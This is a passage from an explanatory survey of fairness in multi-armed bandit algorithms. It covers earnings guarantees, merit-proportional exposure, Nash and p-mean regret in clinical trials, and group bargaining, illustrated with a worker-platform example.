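Sinha also compared BanditQ with the debt method of Li and colleagues, giving that method the exact share of pulls each arm needed. He couldn't include Fair-Learn because one arm needed half the pulls, more than Fair-Learn's quotas allow. Over 300,000 rounds, BanditQ earned more total reward than the debt method, which Sinha attributes to BanditQ reacting to actual rewards instead of averages. The comparison shows only total reward, so some of the lead may again come from BanditQ giving arms less than their guaranteed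 reward.

A larger test used 1,000 arms, two of them protected, with randomly chosen means. BanditQ again met the targets, but with bandit feedback its regret was positive, about 100,000 after three million rounds, because it had to find the best of 1,000 arms by trying them.

Baudry and colleagues repeated the five-arm experiment 200 times, with up to 100,000 rounds, and BanditQ did well again. They then tried three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. When the targets left some rounds to spare, BanditQ had low shortfalls but high regret, the reverse of the first experiment. They conclude that BanditQ's results are hard to predict.

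A likely reason is that the debt is small. With these closely matched arms and 100,000 rounds, holding back what it owes would gain BanditQ only about 30 units of reward, compared with about 3,100 in the five-arm problem. That is too little to offset the reward lost while learning which arm is best.

### Faster rates for the same guarantee

For stochastic rewards, later algorithms improve on the T^(3/4) rates. Baudry and colleagues estimate each arm's mean, reserve probability λ/(estimated mean) for that arm, and give the remaining probability to the arm UCB chooses. They analyse two ways of estimating the means.

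Suppose the margin of error around Cleo's 0.60 is 0.05. An algorithm that uses the upper end, 0.65, reserves 30.8 per cent of the tasks for her, which is probably too little. Her shortfall then grows like √T, because the errors add up even as each one shrinks. The regret stays below a constant if every arm has a target, as with quotas, because the reserved pulls also serve as exploration. An algorithm that uses the lower end, 0.55, reserves 36.4 per cent, which is probably too much. Her shortfall then stays below a constant, but the regret grows like √T.

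Using the lower end can require more tasks than are available, especially early on, when the margins are wide. The second algorithm then uses the upper end instead. Its constant bound on the shortfall holds only if the targets leave some slack, and the bound grows as the slack shrinks.

These results use a stricter measure than Sinha's, because an arm's surplus in one round can't cancel its shortage in another. Baudry and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can keep both regret and shortfalls below order √T on every feasible problem.

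The trade-off disappears if surpluses may cancel shortages over the whole run. Baudry and colleagues built a version that uses the plain average as its estimate and works in phases. If the operator knows T and the targets leave some rounds spare, its shortfall vanishes in the long run and its regret stays below a constant. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, with targets for all three, the constant is about 3.5 accepted tasks. But this version meets all the guarantees first and then runs UCB, so Cleo would get almost nothing during about the last 16 per cent of the run.

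The problem gets harder when tasks differ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues consider a film site that promises each provider a minimum total reward across all genres. Suppose half the platform's tasks are easy and half are hard, and clients accept 75 per cent of Cleo's easy work, 45 per cent of her hard work and 80 per cent of Ana's work of either kind. Giving Cleo only easy tasks meets her target of 0.2 with a fifth of the loss caused by splitting her tasks evenly between easy and hard.

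That policy never gives Cleo a hard task, so the guarantee no longer provides data on how well she does them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that with more than two arms and more than one kind of task, the best policy always excludes some arm from some kind of task. They also gave an example in which any algorithm that does well on every problem has regret of at least order log T, so it can't achieve the constant regret possible in the simpler problem. One of their two algorithms has regret of order log² T and a shortfall of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and the other has these rates swapped.

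All three groups tested their algorithms only on artificial rewards, using simulated arms that have fixed means and never leave. Sinha worried that neglected workers quit, but none of these experiments measures whether a guaranteed income makes them stay.

### When the rewards follow no pattern

BanditQ contains an adversarial learner, and Sinha conjectured that BanditQ would also work when the real rewards are adversarial. Separate research studies a broader problem in which an algorithm picks a point, such as a set of probabilities, and then sees that round's losses and constraints in full.

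*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recounts an early result by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T if the benchmark has to satisfy the constraint only on average over the whole run. Researchers therefore weakened the benchmark. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze achieved regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T by running a standard learner on surrogate costs, much as BanditQ runs one on surrogate rewards. Their benchmark must satisfy the constraint in every round, as *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) points out.

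That condition is hard to meet for minimum earnings. If Cleo would fail the task in some round, she earns nothing in it, however likely she is to be chosen. No set of probabilities meets her target in that round, so there is no benchmark to compare with. The theorem could cover workers whose output varies but never falls too low, but it doesn't cover tasks that clients either accept or reject.

Work in 2026 has improved the rates but has not removed this difficulty. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) reduces the violation to order T^(1/3) when the choices lie in two dimensions, and keeps regret at √T. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) gives one method that comes close to the best rates for both stochastic and adversarial constraints. Slater's condition requires that some choice satisfy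 the constraints with room to spare. For the platform, this means that the targets add up to less than all of the tasks.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) is closer to the platform's situation because it deals directly with bandits. Its bounds on regret and violation worsen gradually as the constraints depart from a fixed distribution, but it needs an assumption like Slater's. For bandits given a description of each task before choosing an arm, *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) starts from BanditQ's T^(3/4) and aims for √T in both regret and violation without that assumption.

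## Give each arm exposure in proportion to its merit

Quotas and earnings targets protect Cleo regardless of merit, and Joseph and colleagues' rule stops protecting Ben once the data show that Ana is better. The remaining option is to make each worker's share of exposure depend on quality, so that better workers get more work and workers who are almost equally good get almost equal amounts.

### Play each arm as often as it would come out on top

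In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) consider an employer who repeatedly hires from several groups. Each group is an arm, and each hire is one draw from it. Liu and colleagues object that Joseph and colleagues' rule lets the employer hire exclusively from a group that is slightly better on average, even though many candidates from other groups would have been better than those hired.

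Calibrated fairness requires an arm's chance of selection to equal the probability that it would give the highest reward if the algorithm could try every arm in that round, with ties broken at random. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The steady arm has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.8, but the risky arm gives the higher reward in 40 per cent of rounds, so it should get 40 per cent of the pulls.

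Applied to single tasks, calibrated fairness gives Ana 38 per cent of the work, Ben 36 per cent and Cleo 26 per cent. The shares are close because most comparisons end in ties, with two or more people succeeding on the same task.

Calibration can favour an arm with a lower mean. If the risky arm gave a reward of 1.1 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise, its mean would be 0.66, yet it would win 60 per cent of the comparisons and get 60 per cent of the pulls. Whether this is unfair depends on whether merit means an arm's average reward or its chance of giving the highest reward in a given round.

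The shares also depend on what counts as one comparison. If the platform compared workers on batches of 100 tasks instead of single tasks, Ana would beat Cleo in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons, and Cleo would get almost nothing. Ben would still beat Ana in about 36 per cent of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues add a smoothness condition, which applies while the algorithm is still learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of arms must satisfy this in every round:

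|πᵢ(t) − πⱼ(t)| ≤ ε₁ · D(i, j) + ε₂

Here π is an arm's probability of being pulled, and D measures how different the two reward distributions are. For rewards of 0 or 1, D is the gap between the success rates. The operator chooses the tolerance ε₂. Smoothness alone is a weak requirement, because choosing arms uniformly at random satisfies it.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm modifies Thompson sampling. The ordinary version draws success rates that settle near 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 as data accumulate, so Ana gets nearly every task. Their version uses each drawn rate to simulate a task, then picks at random among the arms whose simulated task succeeded, or among all the arms if none did. Ana's simulated task fails one time in five no matter how much data the platform has, so Ben and Cleo keep getting work.

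The algorithm first chooses arms at random until it has pulled each one often enough for smoothness to hold for the true success rates. With ε₂ and δ both set to 0.05, the formula requires about 1,450 tasks per worker. After that, with probability 95 per cent, Ana's chance of getting a task exceeds Ben's by at most 14 percentage points.

No algorithm can be calibrated before it knows the arms, so Liu and colleagues measure fairness regret, the total amount by which arms' chances fall short of their calibrated shares. They proved in 2017 that this total grows at most like (KT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Random exploration adds about K²/ε₂² to the fairness regret, and the remaining error adds about ε₂ per round for up to T rounds. The sum is smallest when ε₂ is about K^(2/3)/T^(1/3), which gives the exponent of 2/3.

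### A merit function

Wang and colleagues replaced the probability of being best with a rule that the operator can adjust. The operator chooses a merit function f, which turns a mean reward into a positive number. Every arm must get the same exposure per unit of merit, so if one arm has twice the merit of another, it must get twice the exposure. Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, this leaves exactly one fair policy:

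π*(a) = f(μₐ) / [f(μ₁) + f(μ₂) + … + f(μ_K)]

If merit is the mean reward, Ana gets 0.80/2.18, or 37 per cent of the work, Ben 36 per cent and Cleo 28 per cent.

Setting merit equal to the mean reward gives nearly the same shares as calibrated fairness for the three workers, but the shares can differ widely elsewhere. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe calibrated fairness as this special case. If visitors click on one advertisement 2 per cent of the time and on another 1 per cent of the time, the proportional rule splits exposure 67 to 33. Calibration splits it 50.5 to 49.5, because in almost every round neither advertisement would get a click. Since the two rules aim for different shares, their regret rates apply to different tasks.

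Fairness regret in Wang and colleagues' sense is the total distance between the algorithm's probabilities and the fair ones:

FR(T) = sum over rounds and arms of |π*(a) − πₜ(a)|

Fairness regret in one round runs from 0 to just under 2. With the shares above, a fixed rotation that gives each worker exactly the right number of tasks still has a fairness regret of about 1.3 per round, because the measure uses the probability of choosing each worker in each round. Wang and colleagues also track fair-benchmark regret, which they call reward regret.

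### Learning the fair shares

Their first algorithm, FairX-UCB, repeats these steps:

1. Compute each arm's average reward and a confidence interval around it.
2. Consider every combination of means that lies inside the intervals. For each, work out the fair policy and how much it would earn if those means were true.
3. Adopt the combination with the highest earnings.
4. Use the fair shares for that combination as this round's probabilities, and draw an arm.
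5. Observe the reward and update that arm's average and interval.

Like UCB, FairX-UCB is optimistic about uncertain means, but its optimism can work against a weak arm. Suppose merit is e^(10μ), Ana's mean is known to be 0.80, and the confidence interval for Cleo's mean runs from 0.45 to 0.75. Ordinary UCB would use 0.75 for Cleo. FairX-UCB uses the value that gives the whole policy the highest expected reward per task, which is 0.781 if her mean is 0.75, 0.776 if it is 0.60 and 0.790 if it is 0.45. It therefore assumes 0.45 and gives her 3 per cent of the tasks, although her true mean of 0.60 merits 12 per cent. Her interval narrows with each task she gets, so the error shrinks, but slowly at first.

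Step 3 is difficult to compute. With the same numbers, earnings are higher at both ends of the interval than in the middle, so a search that only moves uphill can stop at the wrong end. Wang and colleagues used such a search as an approximation, taking ten small steps per round.

FairX-TS, the Thompson sampling version, avoids the problem. It draws a plausible mean for each arm, computes the fair shares as if the draws were the true means, and pulls an arm with those probabilities. Even when the draws no longer vary, the algorithm still chooses at random according to merit.

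In 2021 Wang and colleagues proved these bounds for FairX-UCB, up to logarithmic factors:

- reward regret of order √(KT)
- fairness regret of order (L/γ) · √(KT)

Here γ is the smallest merit any arm can have, and L is the steepest slope of the merit function. The reward bound does not depend on the merit function, and it matches the best possible rate for ordinary bandits. FairX-TS has bounds of the same order when averaged over problems with normally distributed means and rewards. A version for linear rewards with d features replaces √(KT) with d√T.

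For three arms and a million rounds, FairX's √(KT) is about 1,700, while Liu and colleagues' (KT)^(2/3) is about 20,800. FairX's figure is lower partly because the algorithm doesn't have to satisfy a smoothness condition in each round.

### Merit that starts near zero or jumps

Some dependence on L and γ is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues proved that if there is no minimum merit, or no limit on steepness, every algorithm has some problem on which its fairness regret is at least 0.015T.

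For the first result, merit equals the mean reward and both arms have means close to zero, so a small change in either mean changes the fair split a lot. With 10,000 rounds, the first arm has mean 0.01 or 0.02, and the second has mean 0.02. The fair split is one third to two thirds in the first case and half to half in the second. Even if the algorithm pulled the first arm in all 10,000 rounds, the noise in its average reward would be about 0.007, too much to distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 reliably.

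The second result uses a merit function that is 1 for any mean up to zero, then rises so steeply that a mean of 0.01 has merit 2. If one arm's mean is 0.01 and the other's is zero, the fair split is two thirds to one third. If both means are zero, the fair split is equal. Again, 10,000 rounds are too few to tell which case is true.

Both constructions use smaller gaps for longer runs, so they don't show that a platform with fixed, well-separated workers would fail forever. The guaranteed error of 0.015 per round is also small, at less than one percentage point of misplaced exposure. But the constructions do rule out some natural-looking merit functions. For example, a platform might want to give double weight to every worker whose acceptance rate is above 79 per cent. Ana would qualify and Ben wouldn't, but a worker whose true rate was almost exactly 79 per cent could stay misclassified however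 long the run.

The upper bound is far above the fairness regret measured in the experiments. With merit e^(4μ) and means between 0 and 1, L/γ is 4e⁴, or about 218. At that value, the explicit bound for three workers exceeds the maximum possible fairness regret until roughly 400 million tasks. The proof divides by the smallest possible merit even for arms whose merit is large. With this merit function, an error of 0.01 in a mean changes that arm's merit by about 4 per cent wherever the mean lies, so the problem is probably much easier than the bound implies.

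### From an even split to winner-takes-all

Wang and colleagues use merit of the form e^(cμ) in their experiments, where the constant c sets how steeply merit rises with the mean reward μ. With only two arms, the weaker one's share is 1/(1 + e^(cΔ)), where Δ is the gap between their mean rewards. The table gives the share that Ben and Cleo would each get against Ana alone.

| c | Ben (gap 0.02) | Cleo (gap 0.20) |
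|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 48% | 31% |
| 10 | 45% | 12% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 200 | 1.8% | practically none |

At c = 4 or c = 10, Ben gets nearly as much work as Ana, which is the purpose of the rule. At c = 200, the fair policy is close to what UCB1 ends up doing after a million tasks, but the fair shares don't depend on T, so Ben's would stay at 1.8 per cent however many tasks followed. A value of c that suits one platform may not suit another. If click rates on a news site range from 2 to 6 per cent, c = 10 gives the most popular article only about 1.5 times the exposure of the least popular.

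Other research uses the same formula, known as softmax, as a means of learning. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) analyses a policy whose steepness changes over time. The policy behaves like uniform sampling when the steepness is low, and increasingly like always choosing the apparent best arm as the steepness grows. That algorithm can phase out its randomness, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the randomness as the goal and keep c fixed.

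### The yeast and news experiments

Wang and colleagues first built a bandit problem from a dataset of 2,417 yeast examples, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes, which served as the arms. In each round the simulator drew an example at random, the algorithm chose a class, and the reward was 1 if the example belonged to it. They used a fifth of the data for tuning, and tuned ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling for low fairness regret too, so that those algorithms weren't at a disadvantage on that measure.

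With c = 4, the ordinary algorithms were giving many classes too little exposure after 2,000 rounds. After two million rounds, they gave virtually all the exposure to class 11, although class 12 had only slightly lower merit. FairX-UCB and FairX-TS converged to the fair shares.

A second comparison used c = 10 and added a simple variant that computes fair shares from plain averages and occasionally explores at random. Fairness regret grew at roughly the predicted rate for all three fair algorithms, and reward regret was well below the worst-case bound. FairX-UCB earned the most reward, partly because it was less fair than FairX-TS. The simple variant did surprisingly well, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a fair policy explores enough by itself because it keeps pulling every arm.

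The news test used logs from Yahoo's front page, where a system had shown articles uniformly at random and recorded about 4.6 million events a day. Because the articles were chosen at random, a new algorithm can be tested on the logs by keeping only the events in which the logged article matches the one the algorithm would have shown. The three fair algorithms performed similarly, and their reward regret levelled off quickly. Their fairness regret followed the theory less closely, because readers' interest in the articles changed over time and the theory assumes that it stays fixed.

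These tests establish that the algorithms deliver the shares that f prescribes, not that sellers or artists would stay longer or feel better treated.

### Choosing several arms at once

Many platforms fill several places per round. In *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) multiply each arm's fair share by the number of places. This works only if no result exceeds 1. With c = 10, Ana's share among the three workers is 51 per cent, so if every task needs two workers, she would have to be chosen for 102 per cent of tasks. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore limit how far one arm's merit may exceed another's. With three arms and two places, the limit is a factor of two.

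Feedback on workers can also arrive late, or never. If clients approve good work at once but take weeks to reject bad work, early averages are too high for everyone, especially workers whose clients are slow to complain. The algorithms for this case calculate a best and a worst case for the missing results. Their fairness regret still grows like √T, plus a term for the delay. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest a threshold as one possible merit function, but they also prove that fairness regret can grow in proportion to T when the merit function jumps, so an operator who wanted a threshold would have to use a ramp instead. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) extends merit-based exposure to arms whose condition keeps changing, and imposes the same two requirements on the merit function.

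When arms work as a team, their individual averages may not be the right measure of merit. The K-Shapley value, proposed in 2026, measures what each arm adds to a team. Arms join a team of at most K members one at a time in random order, and an arm's merit is the average rise in the team's total when it joins, taken over all such teams and orders. This adapts the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the gains from cooperation in game theory.

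Suppose the platform hires two of its three workers to advertise a product. Ana and Ben reach the same 100 people, and Cleo reaches 80 others. Ana adds 100 when paired with Cleo. When paired with Ben, she adds 100 if she comes first and nothing if she comes second, or 50 on average. Her merit is the average over the two pairings, 75, and Ben's is the same. Cleo always adds 80, so she has the highest merit even though she reaches the fewest people. She should be on the team 70 per cent of the time, and Ana and Ben 65 per cent of the time each.

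Learning these values is slow when the platform sees only the team's total. In the worst case, fairness regret grows at least like T^(2/3), and one algorithm achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors. It tries out the partial teams, weights each result to correct for how likely it was to pick that team, and sometimes chooses a team entirely at random. In a simulation on a Facebook network of 534 people, it chose ten people at a time to spread a message. After 100 million trials, its selection frequencies were close to proportional to merit, whereas algorithms that maximised reach kept choosing the same few people.

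### Who chooses the merit function

Wang and colleagues treat f as a design choice that depends on the application, and point out that ordinary reward maximisation is the case of an infinitely steep f. A platform could therefore announce merit-based exposure, set c to 200 and change almost nothing. Ben learns very little from the announcement unless the platform also publishes c and the range of the rewards. *Fairness and Privacy Guarantees in Federated Contextual Bandits* (2024) goes further by letting several agents pool what they learn about the same options while each applies its own merit function. Two agents with the same information about Ben could give him quite different amounts of work.

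A defender can answer that every rule has such a number. Quotas need r and earnings targets need λ, and publishing the constant at least lets anyone who knows the acceptance rates check the shares. Calibrated fairness has no constant to set, but its designer must still choose whether to compare single tasks or batches.

The formula also gives each account its own share, so a person can get more work by opening a second account. With c = 4, Cleo gets 19 per cent of the work shared among the three. If she registers a second account and her clients accept the same proportion of its work, her two accounts together get 32 per cent, and Ana's share drops from 42 to 35 per cent. A platform can only prevent this by checking identities.

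### Why clicks should count as desert

A harder objection is that f depends only on the measured mean reward. A headline may get clicks because of the picture beside it. Prejudiced clients are also a problem, as they are for Joseph and colleagues' rule. If prejudice lowers a worker's acceptance rate by ten percentage points, she gets about two thirds as much work as an equally good colleague when c = 4, and less than 1 per cent as much when c = 50. No increasing merit function can correct this, because it gives the same result for a biased rate as for a deserved one. The estimate may also come from skewed data.

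The usual defence compares this rule with UCB, which uses the same clicks and would eventually give this worker almost nothing. A gentle merit function at least limits the damage. Wang and colleagues can also appeal to fair division, the study of how to split a resource among people with claims on it. Exposure is then a way of dividing the audience's attention, and no one has to believe that a popular song is morally better. This makes the rule easier to accept, but it also gives up much of what the word "merit" seemed to imply.

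The proportional rule is also vulnerable to the kind of manipulation that Zhang and Wang studied, and how much an arm gains by cheating depends on c. If Ben, competing with Ana alone, inflates his acceptance rate from 78 to 79 per cent, his share rises from 48 to 49 per cent when c = 4, but from 27 to 38 per cent when c = 50. A flatter function is therefore safer against fraud, but it sends more work to weak arms.

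Finally, exposure may be a poor measure of how much an arm benefits. In *Combinatorial Allocation Bandits with Nonlinear Arm Utility*, Shibukawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) consider a job site whose revenue comes from the companies that recruit there. A company that can interview five applicants gains little from a sixth, so the researchers model its satisfaction as a function of expected matches that flattens out, and maximise total satisfaction without a fairness rule.

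They simulated 50 job-seekers per round and ten companies, with satisfaction capped at five matches. Over 10,000 rounds, their algorithm produced more satisfaction than FairX, but FairX gave more recommendations to unpopular companies, which their algorithm rarely chose. The test scores every algorithm on satisfaction, which only theirs is designed to maximise, and it assumes that the site knows the satisfaction curve. It still shows a weakness in proportional shares, which keep sending applicants to companies that already have enough. But the least popular companies do worse under the satisfaction rule and would probably prefer FairX.

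## Be fair to the people served, not to the arms

Quotas, earnings targets and merit shares all protect the arms as if they had something to lose. A drug loses nothing when doctors stop prescribing it, so a trial that guaranteed every drug a share of the patients would harm some patients and benefit nobody. Fairness in a trial concerns the patients, especially the early ones.

### Averages that give more weight to a badly served patient

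Let m_t be the expected reward of the patient in round t, calculated before the trial begins. If a doctor will toss a fair coin to choose between a drug with a mean reward of 0.8 and one with a mean reward of 0, the patient's expected reward is 0.4, whichever drug the coin then picks.

Best-arm regret per round is the best mean μ* minus the ordinary average of these expected rewards. Nash regret uses the geometric mean instead:

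μ* − (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T)^(1/T)

The p-mean regret covers a whole family of averages:

μ* − [(m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T]^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. Lower values of p give more weight to whoever does worst, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest reward that any patient expects. For negative values, researchers often write q for −p, so a larger q means stricter fairness.

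Suppose a trial has three patients and the best drug has a mean reward of 0.8. One plan gives two patients the best drug and the third a drug with a mean reward of 0.1. Another plan gives each patient an expected reward of 0.5.

| Average | Patients expect 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | Patients expect 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
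| p = −2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Smallest | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first plan is better by the ordinary average, but the second is better by every other average. One badly served patient matters less in a larger trial, but how much still depends on the average used. Among 1,000 patients, the one with an expected reward of 0.1 adds 0.0007 to ordinary regret per round, 0.0017 to Nash regret and 0.024 to regret at p = −2, which is 34 times the ordinary figure.

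Economists defend these averages with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving a little reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not lower welfare. The averages satisfy this principle whenever p is at most 1.

The theorems assume that every arm's mean reward is at least zero, because the geometric mean of a positive and a negative number has no useful meaning. Researchers justify this assumption by pointing out that trials screen drugs in advance, so none does harm on average, even if some patients suffer side effects.

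The assumption also makes the results depend on where the scale starts. If the trial added 1 to every score, the three patients' expected scores would be 1.8, 1.8 and 1.1. Nash regret would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 although nobody's treatment had changed, while ordinary regret would stay at 0.23. The choice of p therefore means little until someone decides which outcome counts as zero.

### Why UCB needs a random start

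The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so Nash regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. Barman and colleagues found a case where UCB has very low ordinary regret but nearly the highest possible Nash regret. In that case, one drug always works and the other works with probability (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero.

UCB1 tries each drug once first, so one of the first two patients always gets the useless drug. That patient's expected reward is (2e)^(−T), and its T-th root is 1/(2e), or 0.18. The geometric mean therefore can't exceed 0.18, however many later patients get the good drug. UCB1 also returns to the useless drug in predictable later rounds, and each of these multiplies the ceiling by another 0.18. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting Nash regret as 1 − 1/T, where the maximum possible is 1.

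Choosing at random in the early rounds avoids this. If a doctor tosses a coin for each of the first 100 patients out of 10,000, those 100 patients each expect a reward of about 1/2. Their hundred factors of 1/2 lower the geometric mean of the whole trial only from 1 to 0.993.

About 50 of those patients still get the useless drug. The trial counts as fair to them because each had an even chance of getting the good one. Ghosh would reject that reasoning because he wants to judge a trial by the treatments its patients actually received. But his standard is strict, since the geometric mean for the whole trial would be zero if even one patient received a drug with a mean reward of zero.

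Barman and colleagues' own algorithm starts with random choices, then uses a modified index that adds 4√(average · ln T / n) to an arm's average reward, where n is the arm's number of pulls. If a drug has worked for 1 per cent of 1,000 patients in a trial of 10,000, this margin is 0.04. Without the average inside the square root it would be 0.38, and the algorithm would keep choosing a drug that hardly ever works. The algorithm's Nash regret is of order √(K/T) for K arms, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even for ordinary regret.

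Krishna and colleagues run UCB1 after a fixed period of random choices. Their algorithm matches that rate for every p from 0 to 1 and has weaker bounds for negative p. It requires every arm's mean to exceed a threshold of order √K / T^(1/4), which rules out the case in which UCB1 fails. They call this condition mild because the threshold shrinks to zero as T grows, but the threshold includes a constant of 32. Even with two arms, it stays above 1, the highest possible reward, until T passes a billion.

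In October 2025 Sarkar and colleagues removed that condition with an algorithm named Welfarist-UCB, which uses the observed rewards to determine when the random start should end. It treats patients in blocks of K and gives each drug once per block, in a fresh random order. The start ends when one drug has a lower confidence limit above zero and has been given at least 192σ² ln T divided by the square of that limit times, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The algorithm then switches to ordinary UCB.

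The start is shorter when the best drug is better, because its effect shows sooner. The algorithm achieves the √(K/T) rate for Nash regret up to logarithmic factors. Unlike Barman and colleagues' method, it also allows rewards with normally distributed noise and means with no upper limit.

The random phase at the start grows only like ln T, but it can still be long. With a best mean of 0.8, noise of 0.5 and 10,000 patients, the stopping rule requires about 1,000 patients per drug. A trial of two drugs would assign 2,000 patients at random, and a trial of ten drugs would assign all 10,000 at random.

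### What strict fairness adds

For negative p, Welfarist-UCB's regret is of order K^((q+1)/2) / √T, which grows quickly with the number of drugs, K. The only known lower bound on regret was the ordinary √(K/T), so it was unclear whether the fast growth came from strict fairness or from the algorithm. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, July 2026) shows that when q is above 1, every algorithm has regret of at least order σ√(K^q / T) on some problem, and it gives a new algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. When q is between 0 and 1, the ordinary rate is achievable.

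The proof of the lower bound uses K drugs, one with mean reward μ and the rest with mean zero. A patient's expected reward is μ times the probability that the algorithm picks the working drug, which is 1/K at the start. With ten drugs and q = 2, each patient treated while the probability is still 1/K adds 100 times as much to the sum of inverse squares as a patient who is sure to get the working drug.

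An algorithm can't raise its probability of picking the working drug faster than it gains information about which drug works. To reach probability s, it needs at least kl(s, 1/K) of that information, where kl is the same divergence as in the Lai–Robbins formula. Doubling the probability from 1/K to 2/K therefore requires about 0.4/K. One round adds at most s · μ²/(2σ²) on average, which is less than μ²/(Kσ²) while s is below 2/K. The factors of 1/K cancel when we divide the information needed by the information gained per round, so the doubling takes at least order σ²/μ² rounds.

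Each patient in those rounds adds a penalty of order K^q, so the total penalty is of order K^q σ²/μ². Regret is small when μ is large, because the algorithm finds the drug quickly, and when μ is small, because there is little reward to lose. It is largest in between, at μ = σ√(K^q / T), where it is of order μ.

A uniform start is slower because it gives each drug a probability of 1/K until it has tested all the drugs equally, which takes about K times as many rounds. This explains the extra factor of √K in Welfarist-UCB's bound.

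The matching algorithm, UCB-HARE, tests some drugs much sooner than others:

1. Shuffle the drugs and rank them from 1 to K.
2. Treat patients in pairs. One patient in each pair gets a scheduled drug, and a coin decides which patient that is.
3. Build the schedule from the divisors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which gives the ranks 1; 1, 2; 1, 3; 1, 2, 4; and onwards. Rank 1 comes up for every number, rank 2 for every second number and rank 10 for every tenth.
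4. Give the other patient the "anchor", which is the drug with the highest lower confidence limit, provided that limit is above zero. If no drug qualifies, this patient gets the scheduled drug too.
5. Switch to ordinary UCB once there is an anchor and every drug has had enough patients.

The anchor only has to be reliably better than nothing, not the best drug, so that half the patients have some protection while the search continues. Once the algorithm has tested the first a drugs in the ranking, the chance that the best drug is among them, and so that an anchor exists, is a/K. Every patient's expected reward is therefore at least about a quarter of μ* · a/K. This minimum rises as the search goes on, whereas under a uniform start it stays near μ*/K.

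With ten drugs and q = 2, the penalties at the ten stages of the search are proportional to 100, 25, 11 and so on down to 1, for a total of 155. With a uniform start, the penalty on the same scale is 100 at every stage, for a total of 1,000.

The table compares the three guarantees for ten drugs and 10,000 patients. It sets the noise to 1 and leaves out logarithms and constants, including those that depend on q.

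| Strictness | Krishna and colleagues, 2024 | Welfarist-UCB, 2025 | UCB-HARE, 2026 (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| q = 2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| q = 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| q = 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If no drug has a mean above 1, a value of 1 or more guarantees nothing. So at q = 4, even the best possible algorithm has no guarantee in a trial of this size, and each further step in q requires ten times as many patients. In the extreme case, where only the worst-off patient counts, no amount of data helps, because the first patient is treated before anyone knows which drug works and has at best a 1/K chance of getting it.

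These limits come from problems in which nearly all the drugs are useless. If the best drug has a mean of 0.8 and the worst 0.6, a patient who gets the worst one counts only about 2.2 times as much at q = 4 as under the ordinary average. Strict fairness therefore has a serious drawback mainly when a trial includes treatments that may do nothing.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) extends these ideas to linear rewards with d features. Nash regret in earlier work grew with d^(5/4), and the new algorithm reduces it to d/√T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. At the start, the algorithm flips a coin for each patient to choose between the treatments that are most informative about the features and a safe mixture of treatments, whose expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best treatment's.

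### Groups that share the cost of learning

A p-mean doesn't distinguish between kinds of patients, but one kind may bear most of the burden of exploration. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies groups, such as races or age bands, where one group's results can guide another's treatment.

In their simplest example, half the patients are in group A, which can take drugs 1 and 2, and half are in group B, which can take drugs 1 and 3. The mean rewards are 0 for drug 1, 0.5 for drug 2 and 0.7 for drug 3. Drug 1 is therefore the worse choice for both groups, but someone has to try it to find that out.

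With normally distributed noise of variance 1, the Lai–Robbins minimum is 2 ln T / Δ² pulls. Group A on its own would have to try drug 1 about 8 ln T times and would lose 0.5 each time. Group B would need only 4.1 ln T tries, because drug 1 is further below its best drug, but would lose 0.7 each time. If the groups share results, 8 ln T tries are enough for both, and the total loss is smallest if group A makes all of these tries.

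| Regret, in multiples of ln T | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Baek and Farias proved that this happens in general. If one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's best arm, then under every policy with the lowest possible total regret, that group has as much regret with sharing as it would have had alone, up to terms that grow more slowly than ln T.

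KL-UCB, a version of UCB that reaches the Lai–Robbins minimum, produces this outcome without any information about who is disadvantaged. Whenever drug 1's index passes 0.5, a patient from group A tries the drug and the index drops. The index almost never reaches 0.7, so group B rarely tries drug 1.

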